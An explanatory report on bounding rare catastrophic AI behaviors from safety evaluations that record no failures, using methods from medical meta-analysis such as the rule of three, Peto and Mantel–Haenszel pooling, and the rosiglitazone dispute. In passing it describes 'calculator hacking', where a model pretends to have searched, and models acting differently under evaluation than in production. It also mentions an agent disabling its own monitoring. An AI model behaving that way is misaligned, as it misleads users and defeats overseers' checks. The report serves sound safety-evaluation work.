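# Pooling evidence on rare catastrophic model behaviors across many small evaluations

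## What can one evaluation with no failures show about a rare behavior?

AI developers test their models for dangerous behavior before release, and often afterwards. In a safety evaluation, evaluators put a model through a set of situations and count the situations in which it does something dangerous. A situation may be a single typed request, such as a question about making a nerve agent, or a task lasting hours in which the model works as an agent, running programs and using tools with little supervision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations like these as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors search for failures.

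Evaluations of the most serious behaviors usually record no failures. A developer runs a few hundred or a few thousand cases, sees no failure, and has to decide how reassuring that is. Surgeons have long had the same problem with complications that have not happened yet, and statisticians have worked out exactly what a single series without failures can show, provided that a few assumptions hold. One small evaluation shows rather little, which is why evaluators would like to pool results from evaluations with no failures.

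### What evaluators count

A *trial* is an independent opportunity for the behavior to occur in a test. It can be a prompt, an agent run, or a red-team campaign, in which people or programs attack the model to provoke a failure. An *event* is a trial in which evaluators recorded the dangerous behavior. The *rate*, written p, is the probability of an event per trial for a given model, scoring rule and test distribution (the population of situations from which the trials come). The *upper bound* is the highest rate compatible with the data at a stated confidence, here 95 percent.

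"No events in 1,000 trials" means little until the evaluator says what counts as a trial. The trials might be a thousand prompts tried once each or fifty prompts tried twenty times each. The first design covers more situations but reveals less about each one. Repetition matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected twenty responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A single response agreed with the majority verdict on its prompt 92.5 percent of the time, so testing each prompt once would misclassify about 7.5 percent of prompts.

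Repeating a prompt helps less as the behavior gets rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million and a budget of ten responses per prompt. The chance of seeing the output at least once in those ten responses is about one in 100,000.

The scoring rule matters as much as the unit. A stricter judge, one that flags borderline answers, produces a higher rate from the same responses. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, the method of eliciting the behavior, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

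### Test rates, deployment rates and capabilities

Steph Batalis, a biologist who writes on AI, recommends reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks about any result what the researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports. An evaluation with no failures measures how often the behavior occurs on the test inputs, but the people who rely on the evaluation usually want to know how often the behavior will occur in deployment or whether the model is capable of it at all.

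According to Kaur, drawing conclusions about deployment from a test requires enough trials to separate a signal from chance, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness beyond the particular test items, so that a pass shows more than that the model has learned to pass the test. Running more trials of the same kind helps only with the first requirement.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecast rates of model behaviors with the rates later seen in production. The researchers took de-identified user conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. OpenAI now uses this method in its pre-release reviews, alongside targeted evaluations and red-teaming. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five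 of the production rates, a good result for behaviors this rare. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the realized rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which running more simulated conversations would not have removed.

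Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in production. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Sometimes the test set lacks the situation that matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes novel failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed and that staff met during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

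Whether a model can produce a dangerous output is a separate question from how often it does. A model that refuses 10,000 plain requests for a recipe may still produce it for a skilled attacker. As Kaur observes, a clean result on ordinary prompts is almost no evidence against the capability, because a capable model that rarely produces the output would very probably have passed too. One dangerous output, if reproduced, is strong evidence of the capability.

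### Deriving the bound

Suppose a model shows the behavior at a rate of p per trial and the trials are independent. The chance that one trial passes without an event is 1 − p, and the chance that all n trials do is (1 − p)^n. With a rate of 1 percent and 250 trials, that is 0.99^250, or about 8 percent, so a clean evaluation would be mildly surprising but not incompatible with that rate. With a rate of 2 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent, and most people would call a clean evaluation incompatible with that rate.

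The convention is to draw the line at 5 percent. The upper bound is then the rate at which a clean result would have had exactly that chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 trials, 0.05^(1/250) is 0.98809, so the bound is 0.01191, or 1.19 percent.

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 2.996 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

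| Trials with no events | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n | Bound as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.191% | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 1 in 3,339 |
| 100,000 | 0.002996% | 0.003% | 1 in 33,381 |

A 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule well known in medicine. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no complications. They advise using it for more than 30 patients, though even with 20 it gives a bound of 15 percent, compared with an exact value of 14 percent. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had recorded a major vascular injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, which by the rule of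 three corresponds to series of roughly 750 and 25 patients.

The rule also gives the number of failure-free trials needed to reach a target bound. An evaluator needs 299 to bring the bound down to 1 percent, and each further tenfold reduction requires ten times as many trials.

Evaluations with some events need a more general method. The familiar textbook interval adds a margin to the observed proportion, calculated from that proportion. With zero events the margin is zero, which would suggest that the model is perfectly safe after a single trial. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) deals with this problem in clinical studies. The standard exact alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. For k events in n trials, its upper limit is the event rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer events is 5 percent. When k is zero, this reduces to the formula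 above. A single event in 10,000 trials raises the upper limit from 3.0 to 4.7 per 10,000.

Many papers report a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows 2.5 percent for error at each end. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.61 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 1.94 to 6.10 percent. The one-sided upper bound from the same counts would be about 5.7 percent. For an evaluation with no failures, using a two-sided interval changes the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7, so readers comparing bounds need to check whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

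### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes the procedure for calculating the bound. If evaluators ran many evaluations and calculated the bound after each, it would be at or above the true rate in at least 95 percent of them, whatever the true rates were.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the procedure is across many evaluations, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the bound. Suppose a laboratory's models all have a true rate of 2 percent, and it tests each of them in 250 trials. About one model in 156 will show no failures, and its evaluators will report an upper bound of 1.19 percent. The procedure is still working as intended, because the bound is rarely too low across all the laboratory's evaluations, even though it is too low in every evaluation with no failures. To attach a probability to one model's rate, an evaluator must also say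 how plausible the various rates were before the test, which statisticians call a prior.

The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. If the same model completes one evaluation of 250 trials and another of 10,000 with no failures in either, the two bounds differ by a factor of forty. Eypasch and colleagues make this point about surgery, where a small series has a higher upper limit than a large one even though the operation is no more dangerous. A model with a true rate of one in a million will almost always complete 250 trials without a failure, and a model with a rate of one in 1,000 will do so 78 percent of the time. Treating the observed zero as the true rate is the opposite mistake, because, as Chang (2026) notes in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, no finite run of identical outcomes justifies saying that an event's probability is zero.

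People sometimes use the upper bound in later calculations as a cautious estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this caution may backfire when the numbers are used for predictions or decisions. For example, a company choosing between an old model with no failures in 10,000 trials and a new one with none in 250 would treat the new model as forty times as dangerous only because testers had run fewer trials on it.

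### What a small bound leaves open at scale

Ten thousand trials with no failures give an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures, and a billion uses about 300,000. These are upper bounds on the expected number, and the true number could well be zero, but the evaluation can't rule them out even if every use resembles a test trial. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take about three billion trials with no failures.

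Three hundred rude replies in a million may be tolerable, but even one case of a model helping with a biological weapon or an agent disabling its own monitoring could be too many.

### OpenAI's test for novel misbehavior

Williams and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to an unusually large sample of real traffic, about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. They preregistered their hypotheses for GPT-5.4, filing them and the rules for judging them before looking at the outcomes. One hypothesis was that no novel misaligned behavior would occur at a rate of about 0.003 percent or higher. "Novel" meant any type that did not fit the 20 categories the company was already tracking. Each trial was one conversation from between 7 and 21 days after release, scored on the model's final reply.

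By the rule of three, 700,000 clean trials would give a bound of 0.00043 percent. The researchers' threshold is nearly seven times higher, for two reasons. First, they assumed that their automated audit would always detect a new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times, but not that it would detect a single example. So they needed the rate at which *fewer than ten* occurrences, rather than *none*, would be improbable. With the usual 5 percent allowance for error, this change alone raises the threshold to about 0.0022 percent, or some 16 expected occurrences in the sample.

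The second reason is that several new types might exist at once, and the researchers could miss any of them. They assumed at most ten types and divided the 5 percent among them, leaving 0.5 percent for each. A type's chance of appearing fewer than ten times falls to 0.5 percent when it is expected to appear about 20 times. Twenty in 700,000 is 0.00286 percent, which they rounded for the registered threshold.

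The audit found no novel type, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on the assumption of perfect recall at ten occurrences, which has little direct support. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which that behavior first appeared. The researchers call this limited evidence because it concerns one relatively common behavior. The result also covers only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the sample excluded enterprise customers, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not agreed to the use of their data.

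Even if the threshold holds, it allows 28,600 cases of a new misbehavior in a billion conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations have the same limit. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### The attraction of pooling

Few evaluators can run 700,000 trials, especially when each trial is a day-long agent run or a red-team campaign, but many have run 250. Forty clean evaluations of that size contain 10,000 trials in total. If they can be treated as one evaluation, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^250 raised to the fortieth power, or (1 − p)^10,000. The upper bound on p then drops from 1.19 percent to 0.03 percent without any new tests. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce no failures in a single evaluation 78 percent of the time,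 but would produce none across all forty only about once in 22,000 attempts.

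## How do medical researchers pool trials in which almost nothing happened?

Adding up forty clean evaluations treats them as one large evaluation. Medical researchers have pooled small studies of rare harms for decades. They usually calculate a result within each study and then average those results, which is called meta-analysis, and they seldom add up patients as if they came from a single study. The standard formulas for meta-analysis fail when a group of patients has no events, which is common when the harm is rare. Statisticians have proposed many repairs, but each fails under some conditions.

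In medicine, a "trial" is a whole experiment. Below, the experiment is called a *study*, and "trial" keeps its earlier meaning, so each patient is one trial, an opportunity for an event such as a heart attack. Most of these studies compare patients who receive a treatment with a control group who receive a placebo or a different treatment. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, so the groups differ only by chance, apart from the treatment.

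### Pooling odds ratios

Take three invented studies:

| Study | Events in treatment group | Events in control group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| B | 3 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| C | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

Each row condenses a two-by-two table. Let a and b be the numbers of treated patients with and without the event, and c and d the same numbers in the control group. The odds of an event are a/b under treatment and c/d in the control group, so the odds ratio is ad/bc. In study A the odds ratio is (8 × 996)/(992 × 4), or 2.01. For rare events the odds ratio is almost equal to the ratio of the two risks, which here is exactly 2.

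Analysts work with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio because estimates scatter more symmetrically on that scale. Its standard error is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d). For study A, the log odds ratio is 0.697 and the standard error is 0.614, which gives a two-sided 95 percent interval for the odds ratio from 0.60 to 6.69. Nearly all of the variance of 0.377 comes from the 12 patients who had events, and the other 1,988 patients contribute only 0.002.

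To pool several studies, analysts take a weighted average, Σwy/Σw, where y is a study's log odds ratio and w is its weight. In the inverse-variance method, w is one divided by the squared standard error, so precise studies count for more. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and its alternatives for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence.

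Analysts who use a common-effect model assume that the true odds ratio is the same in every study. Those who use a random-effects model assume that the true log odds ratios vary between studies with variance τ², which they add to each study's squared standard error before calculating the weights. The best-known method for estimating τ², by DerSimonian and Laird, starts from Q, the weighted sum of the squared differences between the studies' results and the pooled result. If the studies differ only by chance, Q should be about one less than the number of studies. The method rescales any excess to estimate τ².

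### What to add to nothing

Study B has no events in its control group, so its odds ratio, (3 × 500)/(497 × 0), and its standard error, which contains 1/0, are both undefined. Study C's odds ratio is zero divided by zero, so even the direction of the effect is undefined.

The usual fix, called a *continuity correction*, is to add 0.5 to every cell of a table that contains a zero. Most software does this automatically. For study B, it gives an odds ratio of (3.5 × 500.5)/(497.5 × 0.5), or 7.04, with an interval from 0.36 to 137. Adding 0.1 instead would give an odds ratio of 31, and the data give no reason to prefer either constant.

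With the 0.5 correction, the inverse-variance method gives a pooled odds ratio of 2.40 for studies A and B. Q is 0.59, below the average of 1 expected by chance, so the estimate of τ² is zero and the random-effects and common-effect results are identical. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, note that random-effects analyses often reduce to common-effect ones when events are rare. The true effects may well differ, but the studies contain too few events to show it.

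According to Deeks and colleagues, the 0.5 correction usually biases a study's result toward no difference and overstates its variance, so the study gets too little weight. When the groups differ in size, the correction also makes a study with no events appear to show an effect. For example, if there are no events among 100 treated patients and none among 300 controls, adding 0.5 to each cell gives an odds ratio of 2.99.

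Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert proposed two better corrections in 2004. One makes the addition to each group proportional to the reciprocal of the other group's size. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the additions as n₁/(n₁ + n₂) for the treated cells and n₂/(n₁ + n₂) for the control cells, where n₁ is the number of treated patients and n₂ the number of controls. In the lopsided example these are 0.25 and 0.75, and the odds ratio is exactly 1. With equal groups both additions are 0.5, so the arbitrariness in study B remains. For the other correction, analysts calculate a preliminary pooled odds ratio from studies with events in both groups and choose additions consistent with it. This requires at least one such study.

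### Peto, Mantel–Haenszel and exact methods

Peto's method, which dates from 1985, avoids dividing by the counts in the cells. For each study the analyst calculates E, the number of events that the treatment group would have on average if the treatment made no difference, and subtracts it from O, the number it did have. Study A had 12 events and equal groups, so E is 6 and O − E is 2. The analyst also calculates V, the variance of O under the same assumption:

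V = n₁n₂m(N − m) / (N²(N − 1))

Here m is the total number of events and N the total number of patients. V is 2.98 for study A and 0.75 for study B. The pooled log odds ratio is Σ(O − E)/ΣV = 3.5/3.73 = 0.938, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55. Study C adds zero to both sums.

Peto's method is an approximation that works for small effects but can badly underestimate large ones. When groups are equal and events rare, V is about a quarter of the number of events. If every event falls in the treatment group, O − E is half the number of events, so the estimated log odds ratio can't exceed about 2, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 7.4. For a treatment that multiplies the risk by ten, the method gives an odds ratio of about 5.1 no matter how many patients the studies enroll.

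The Mantel–Haenszel method (1959) sums the numerator and denominator terms of the odds ratio across studies before dividing, giving a pooled odds ratio of Σ(ad/N)/Σ(bc/N). For the three invented studies this is 5.484/1.984, or 2.76. The zero in study B is not a problem because study A contributes a nonzero term to the denominator. The method fails only when the same cell is zero in every study. Deeks and colleagues warn that many programs apply the 0.5 correction even when it isn't needed, which brings back the bias. Both the Peto and the Mantel–Haenszel methods assume a common effect across studies, and their usual confidence intervals depend on a normal approximation that is doubtful with a handful of events.

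Exact methods avoid that approximation. The classical version treats the total number of events in each study as fixed and considers only how those events were split between the groups. If the groups are the same size and events are rare, each event independently falls in the treatment group with probability of roughly ψ/(1 + ψ), where ψ is the odds ratio. Studies A and B had 15 events in total, 11 of them in the treatment group, so the estimate of ψ is 11/4, or 2.75.

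| Method | Pooled odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse variance, 0.5 added, A and B only | 2.40 | 0.79 to 7.31 |
| Inverse variance, 0.5 added, A, B and C | 2.25 | 0.77 to 6.57 |
| Peto | 2.55 | 0.93 to 7.05 |
| Mantel–Haenszel, no correction | 2.76 | 0.88 to 8.70 |
| Exact, by coin tosses | 2.75 | 0.81 to 11.8 |

The exact interval is the widest because it guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, and with so few possible outcomes its actual coverage is usually higher than that. With a little more data, the choice of method can determine whether an interval excludes 1, the usual criterion for a "statistically significant" harm.

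Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2009), in *Why add anything to nothing?*, use a different measure, the difference between the arcsines of the square roots of the two risks. Its approximate variance depends only on the sizes of the groups, so zero counts need no correction. However, the result is in units that few doctors could interpret.

### Modeling the counts directly

Analysts can also fit one statistical model to all the counts at once. In logistic regression, they describe the log odds of an event as a baseline for the study plus an effect of treatment. In a logistic *mixed* model, they let the baselines, the effects or both vary between studies according to a normal distribution. A group with no events is then just a low count. Wei and colleagues describe a version in which the treatment and control risks each have their own distribution across studies and may be correlated. In their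 simulations, this version performed best when there were many studies. With few studies, they preferred their own continuity correction, a variant of adding 0.5.

Fitting these models can fail when events are scarce, because the computer finds no stable best answer. In *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) recommend them as the first choice only if the pooled studies contain at least ten events in the treatment groups and ten in the control groups. They consider the models unusable if either the treatment groups or the control groups have no events at all.

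The beta-binomial model replaces the normal distribution with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each study's control risk is a draw from a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the number of events then follows from that risk and the size of the group. The average risk μ is α/(α + β). The correlation ρ between two patients in the same group of the same study is 1/(α + β + 1). The number of events among n patients has a variance of

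nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent patients, and the part inside is the factor by which differences between studies inflate it. For a group of 1,000, a ρ of only 0.001 doubles the variance.

In the standard version, analysts pool all the control groups, pool all the treatment groups, and compare the two. This loses the link between treated patients and the controls in their own study, which randomization was meant to create. Mathes and colleagues restore the link by basing the estimation on the total count of each study's table.

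### How the methods compare in simulations

In a simulation, researchers choose the true effect, generate thousands of artificial sets of studies, and count how often each method gets the effect right. Bradburn, Deeks and colleagues compared 12 methods this way in *Much ado about nothing* (2007). They modeled their data on three real meta-analyses of 5 to 19 studies. Event rates in the control group ranged from 0.1 to 10 percent, and treatments either left the risk unchanged or multiplied it by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.2.

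Most of the common methods were biased when events were rare. The inverse-variance methods and Mantel–Haenszel with a 0.5 correction did worst. At event rates below 1 percent, Peto's method had the least bias and the most power to detect an effect, as long as the groups were of similar size and the effect was not exceptionally large. When those conditions were not met, uncorrected Mantel–Haenszel, logistic regression and an exact method did better and performed similarly. Deeks and colleagues report that Sweeting's 2004 simulations also favored Peto's method for very rare events. They add that at a risk of one in 1,000, it was still the best method tested even when the treatment cut the risk by 80 percent. Its bias was never more than 6 percent of the control group's risk.

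That last result is compatible with the ceiling on Peto's estimates because it concerns sparse data, in which the interval is so wide that a moderate bias hardly matters. With more events, the interval narrows and the bias can push it off the true value. In *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) simulated sets of 48 studies with control risks of up to 8 percent. With a true odds ratio of 2, Peto's 95 percent interval contained the true value in 97 percent of 500 runs. This coverage fell to 84 percent at an odds ratio of 3, 47 percent at 4, 7 percent at 5, and zero at 6 and above. Coverage for Mantel–Haenszel intervals stayed between 93 and 97 percent throughout.

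In *Statistical methods for meta-analyses including information from studies without any events*, Kuss (2015) ran simulations with true parameters taken from real meta-analyses. For each of the usual effect measures, Kuss found a valid method that used studies with no events in either group and needed no continuity correction. These methods all allowed the true risks to vary between studies, and Kuss concluded that they could improve on Peto's method.

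Mathes and colleagues later tested beta-binomial models in 12 scenarios, each with 10,000 simulated meta-analyses. The scenarios combined a median of three or nine studies, control risks of 1, 2 or 5 percent, and the presence or absence of an effect. The researchers generated the data from a different model so that the test did not favor the beta-binomial. The comparison method, inverse-variance with continuity corrections, had the worst bias and very low power. The beta-binomial models were less biased, but the standard version converged in only about 95 percent of runs in most scenarios, and the version that preserves randomization converged in as few as 88 percent. Coverage was also sometimes below the nominal level, falling to about 90 percent for the standard version with few studies and a 1 percent control risk. With a median of three studies, every method had low power.

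Some models gave absurd estimates. In one simulated set of seven studies, the largest had five events in each group and the other six had four in total. A beta-binomial model that did not respect randomization gave a log odds ratio of about 400 trillion, while the version that did gave −0.29. In another set, with extreme heterogeneity, the version that respects randomization gave the absurd estimate and the other did not. Errors this large are obvious, but analysts need to check that a model has converged before relying on its interval.

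### Rosiglitazone

The best-known dispute over these methods concerned rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug sold as Avandia. In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a meta-analysis of 48 studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two of the studies were large. The other 46 had at most 1,172 patients in any group and were not designed to measure heart attacks. Using Peto's method, Nissen and Wolski found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent (odds ratio 1.43, interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds ratio for death from cardiovascular causes was 1.64 (interval 0.98 to 2.74).

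Across all those patients there were only 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the control groups. Simply adding up the trials would have hidden the danger. More patients received the drug than a comparison treatment, so the crude rate was roughly 0.6 percent in both groups, and slightly lower on the drug. One large study, ADOPT, explains most of the discrepancy between these totals and the results within trials. It followed patients for about four years, so many of them had heart attacks, and it had twice as many controls as patients on rosiglitazone. Its 41 heart attacks among 2,895 controls raised the overall control rate, even though the rate within ADOPT was higher on the drug (27 of 1,456). This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

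Peto's method gave no weight to the 10 studies without a heart attack in either group, or to the 25 without a cardiovascular death. Diamond, Bax and Kaul challenged this treatment of the data later in 2007 and judged the drug's effects uncertain. *Meta-analysis for rare events* (Böhning, 2015) lists nine further analyses by other researchers, published between 2007 and 2010. Some meta-analyses confirmed the original finding, while others were inconclusive.

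When Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the 48 studies, Mantel–Haenszel gave almost the same interval for heart attacks as Peto, from 1.03 to 1.98. Their own exact method gave 0.98 to 2.12. For each candidate odds ratio, they simulate the studies many times under various baseline risks, and keep the candidate if the real data would not be too surprising under at least one set of baselines. The exact interval includes 1, so by the usual convention the harm is no longer statistically significant. But its lower limit is only about 0.05 lower, and most of both intervals lies well above 1, so the difference between them would not justify opposite decisions by a regulator.

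More data came from RECORD, a randomized study of 4,447 patients that was already under way in 2007 and reported in 2009. Rosiglitazone made almost no difference to the study's main outcome, hospitalization or death from cardiovascular causes, with a hazard ratio (a comparison of event rates over time) of 0.99. For heart attacks the ratio was 1.14, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which is compatible with both no effect and the 43 percent increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. Heart failure was about twice as common on the drug. Critics pointed out that doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking, which could have affected which events the doctors reported.

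In September 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted rosiglitazone to patients whom other drugs did not help, and European regulators suspended it. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the data from the RECORD trial and reclassified the events, with results close to the original ones. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013 and the remainder in 2015. The affair also changed what regulators demanded of other drugs. From December 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in cardiovascular risk, whereas before it had been enough to find no significant harm. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 if the maker wanted to avoid a further large study afterwards.

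### Do studies with no events in either group count?

Nissen and Wolski's method left out *double-zero studies*, which had no events in either the treatment or the control group. The case for leaving them out comes from treating each event as a coin toss that lands on treatment or control, since a study without events has no tosses. The analyst calculates the probability of each study's observed split, given its total number of events, and multiplies these probabilities across studies. If a study's total is zero, only one split is possible and its probability is 1 whatever the odds ratio, so including the study doesn't change the result.

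Warren, Abrams and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic review of methods used in meta-analyses*, hold that a trial with no events in either group contains no information about the size of an odds ratio or relative risk. Deeks and colleagues agree, because two very low risks may differ by a factor of a hundred in either direction and still produce no events. They add that the larger group's lower upper bound doesn't show that its risk is lower, because the investigators chose the group sizes, which carry no information about the treatment.

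Double-zero studies do count in a pooled *risk difference*, the treatment group's risk minus the control group's, because a difference of zero can be averaged like any other number. The Mantel–Haenszel risk difference for studies A and B is 4.7 extra events per 1,000 patients, and including study C, whose risk difference is zero, lowers it to 3.7. However, the usual formula gives study C a variance of zero, so an inverse-variance analysis would give it infinite weight. Simulations by Bradburn and colleagues also showed that risk-difference methods give overly wide intervals and have low power when events are rare, which is a serious weakness in a search for harms.

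Friedrich, Adhikari and Beyene (2007), in *Inclusion of zero total event trials in meta-analyses maintains analytic consistency*, object that the set of studies in a review should not depend on the choice of measure. In their view, double-zero studies show that the event rates in both groups are low and relatively equal, and omitting them risks exaggerating the effect. They reanalyzed three published reviews with and without these studies, using a 0.5 correction and a random-effects model:

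- In a review of low-dose dopamine, more than 70 percent of the studies had no deaths in either group. Including them narrowed the intervals and left the estimates alone.
- In a review of antibiotics to prevent rheumatic fever, more than half of the studies were double-zero. Including them shrank the apparent benefit, which remained significant.
- In a review of heparin after hip surgery, there were 8 non-fatal lung clots among 245 treated patients and none among 292 controls. A third of the studies were double-zero. Including them made the risk difference lose its significance.

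The changes were small for odds ratios and relative risks. Some of the change comes from the correction itself. Adding 0.5 to every cell of study C gives it half an event in each group and an odds ratio of exactly 1, so the estimate in the second row of the earlier table is closer to 1 and has a narrower interval than the one in the first. Warren and colleagues consider this an incorrect way to include such studies. Excluding double-zero studies does not always exaggerate the effect, however. Mathes and colleagues reanalyzed 60 studies of stroke after heart bypass surgery, of which 35 were double-zero. The inverse-variance method, which excluded those 35, gave an estimate much closer to no effect than the beta-binomial models, which included them.

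A better argument for inclusion uses the other studies to estimate the baseline risk. Suppose an analyst has good reason to expect events in about 4 in 1,000 control patients in study C, as in study A. If the treatment does nothing, the chance of no events among study C's 400 treated patients is 0.996^400, or 20 percent. If the treatment raises the risk to 1 percent, the chance is 0.99^400, or 1.8 percent. A treatment group with no events is then about eleven times as likely if the treatment is harmless. But if the analyst assumes nothing about the baseline risk, it could be one in a million, and a group with no events would be unsurprising whether or not the treatment is harmful. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the analyst is willing to assume that the studies' baseline risks are similar. Beta-binomial models and many logistic mixed models include that assumption, unlike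 the coin-toss analysis.

Xu and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Böhning and Sangnawakij that supports excluding double-zero studies, because these studies contribute nothing to the likelihood under a conditional binomial model and a matching Poisson model. Chen and colleagues favor including them, partly because doing so narrowed their exact intervals for rosiglitazone. For cardiovascular death, the interval shrank from 0.85–3.80 to 0.96–3.28.

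That narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks. The method allows each study any baseline risk, including one so low that the study would almost always have no events. Adding such a study can't rule out an odds ratio that the other studies allowed, so in theory the interval should stay the same or widen. The narrowing more likely comes from the computer's search for the best baseline risks. For studies with no events in a group, the search starts from a risk seen in studies with events, and it may never reach the very low values.

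### What reviewers do in practice

Xu and colleagues examined 640 systematic reviews of adverse events, published in 2008–2011 and 2015–2020. At least 406 included a study with no events in one or both groups, and 223 had double-zero studies, which have no events in either group. 170 of these 223 reviews (76 percent) left the double-zero studies out of the pooled analysis, and 148 of the 170 did not discuss how this might have affected the result. Only 131 of the 406 stated how they dealt with zeros, and 53 tried a second method to see whether the result changed.

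Practice barely improved between the two periods. The share of reviews that excluded double-zero studies fell from 83 to 74 percent, which could be due to chance. Among reviews with double-zero studies, the use of continuity corrections rose from 7 to 16 percent, even though statisticians had been warning against them since at least 2004. One of 169 reviews in the later period used a beta-binomial model. Xu and colleagues also found four reviews that added up patients as if they came from a single study, the error that would have hidden the heart attacks on rosiglitazone.

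They recommend trying several methods, with and without the double-zero studies, which is sensible if reviewers choose the main method before seeing the results. Deeks and colleagues also raise a problem that no formula can fix. When a published report does not mention a harm, it may be because no patient suffered it or because nobody was looking for it.

### From two groups to one rate

Some questions about AI models do involve two groups. A developer might test a model with and without a new safeguard, or compare an old model with its successor, and find few failures in either group. The methods above apply directly to such comparisons, although Peto's method is risky if a safeguard might cut failures tenfold.

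A safety bound concerns one absolute rate. The forty clean evaluations of 250 trials each have no control group, so there is no ratio to estimate. Even with a control group, the Peto, Mantel–Haenszel and coin-toss methods would give no estimate from a pool without events. But trials without events still provide information about the absolute rate. Study C adds nothing to a coin-toss analysis of the odds ratio, but because none of its 400 treated patients had an event, the one-sided upper bound on their risk is 0.75 percent.

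In exchange, evaluators lose the protection of a control group. A study that follows patients for four years will record far more heart attacks than one that lasts six months, but the longer follow-up affects both groups, so much of its influence cancels out in the ratio. Deeks and colleagues note that ratios are on average more consistent across studies than absolute differences in risk. Harder prompts or a stricter judge would likewise affect both models in a comparison, but in an evaluation of a single model, nothing cancels their effect on the rate. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers with sparse data to look first for any signal of harm and treat heterogeneity as secondary. Evaluators who pool single rates have to address heterogeneity from the start, because the bound depends on how much the rates differ between evaluations.

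## What bound follows when every pooled evaluation reports zero?

The bound of 0.03 percent for forty clean evaluations of 250 trials each assumes that all 10,000 trials are independent and share one rate, which is unlikely when the evaluations differ in their prompts, tasks and judges. Standard meta-analysis software can allow for such differences, and it can pool single rates as well as comparisons between two groups, but with forty zeros the usual formulas give bounds that are either far too high or too low. A model designed for varying rates does better, but its bound can be anywhere from 0.03 to 7.2 percent, depending on how much the rate varies between evaluations, which can't be estimated from forty zeros.

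### Standard formulas applied to forty zeros

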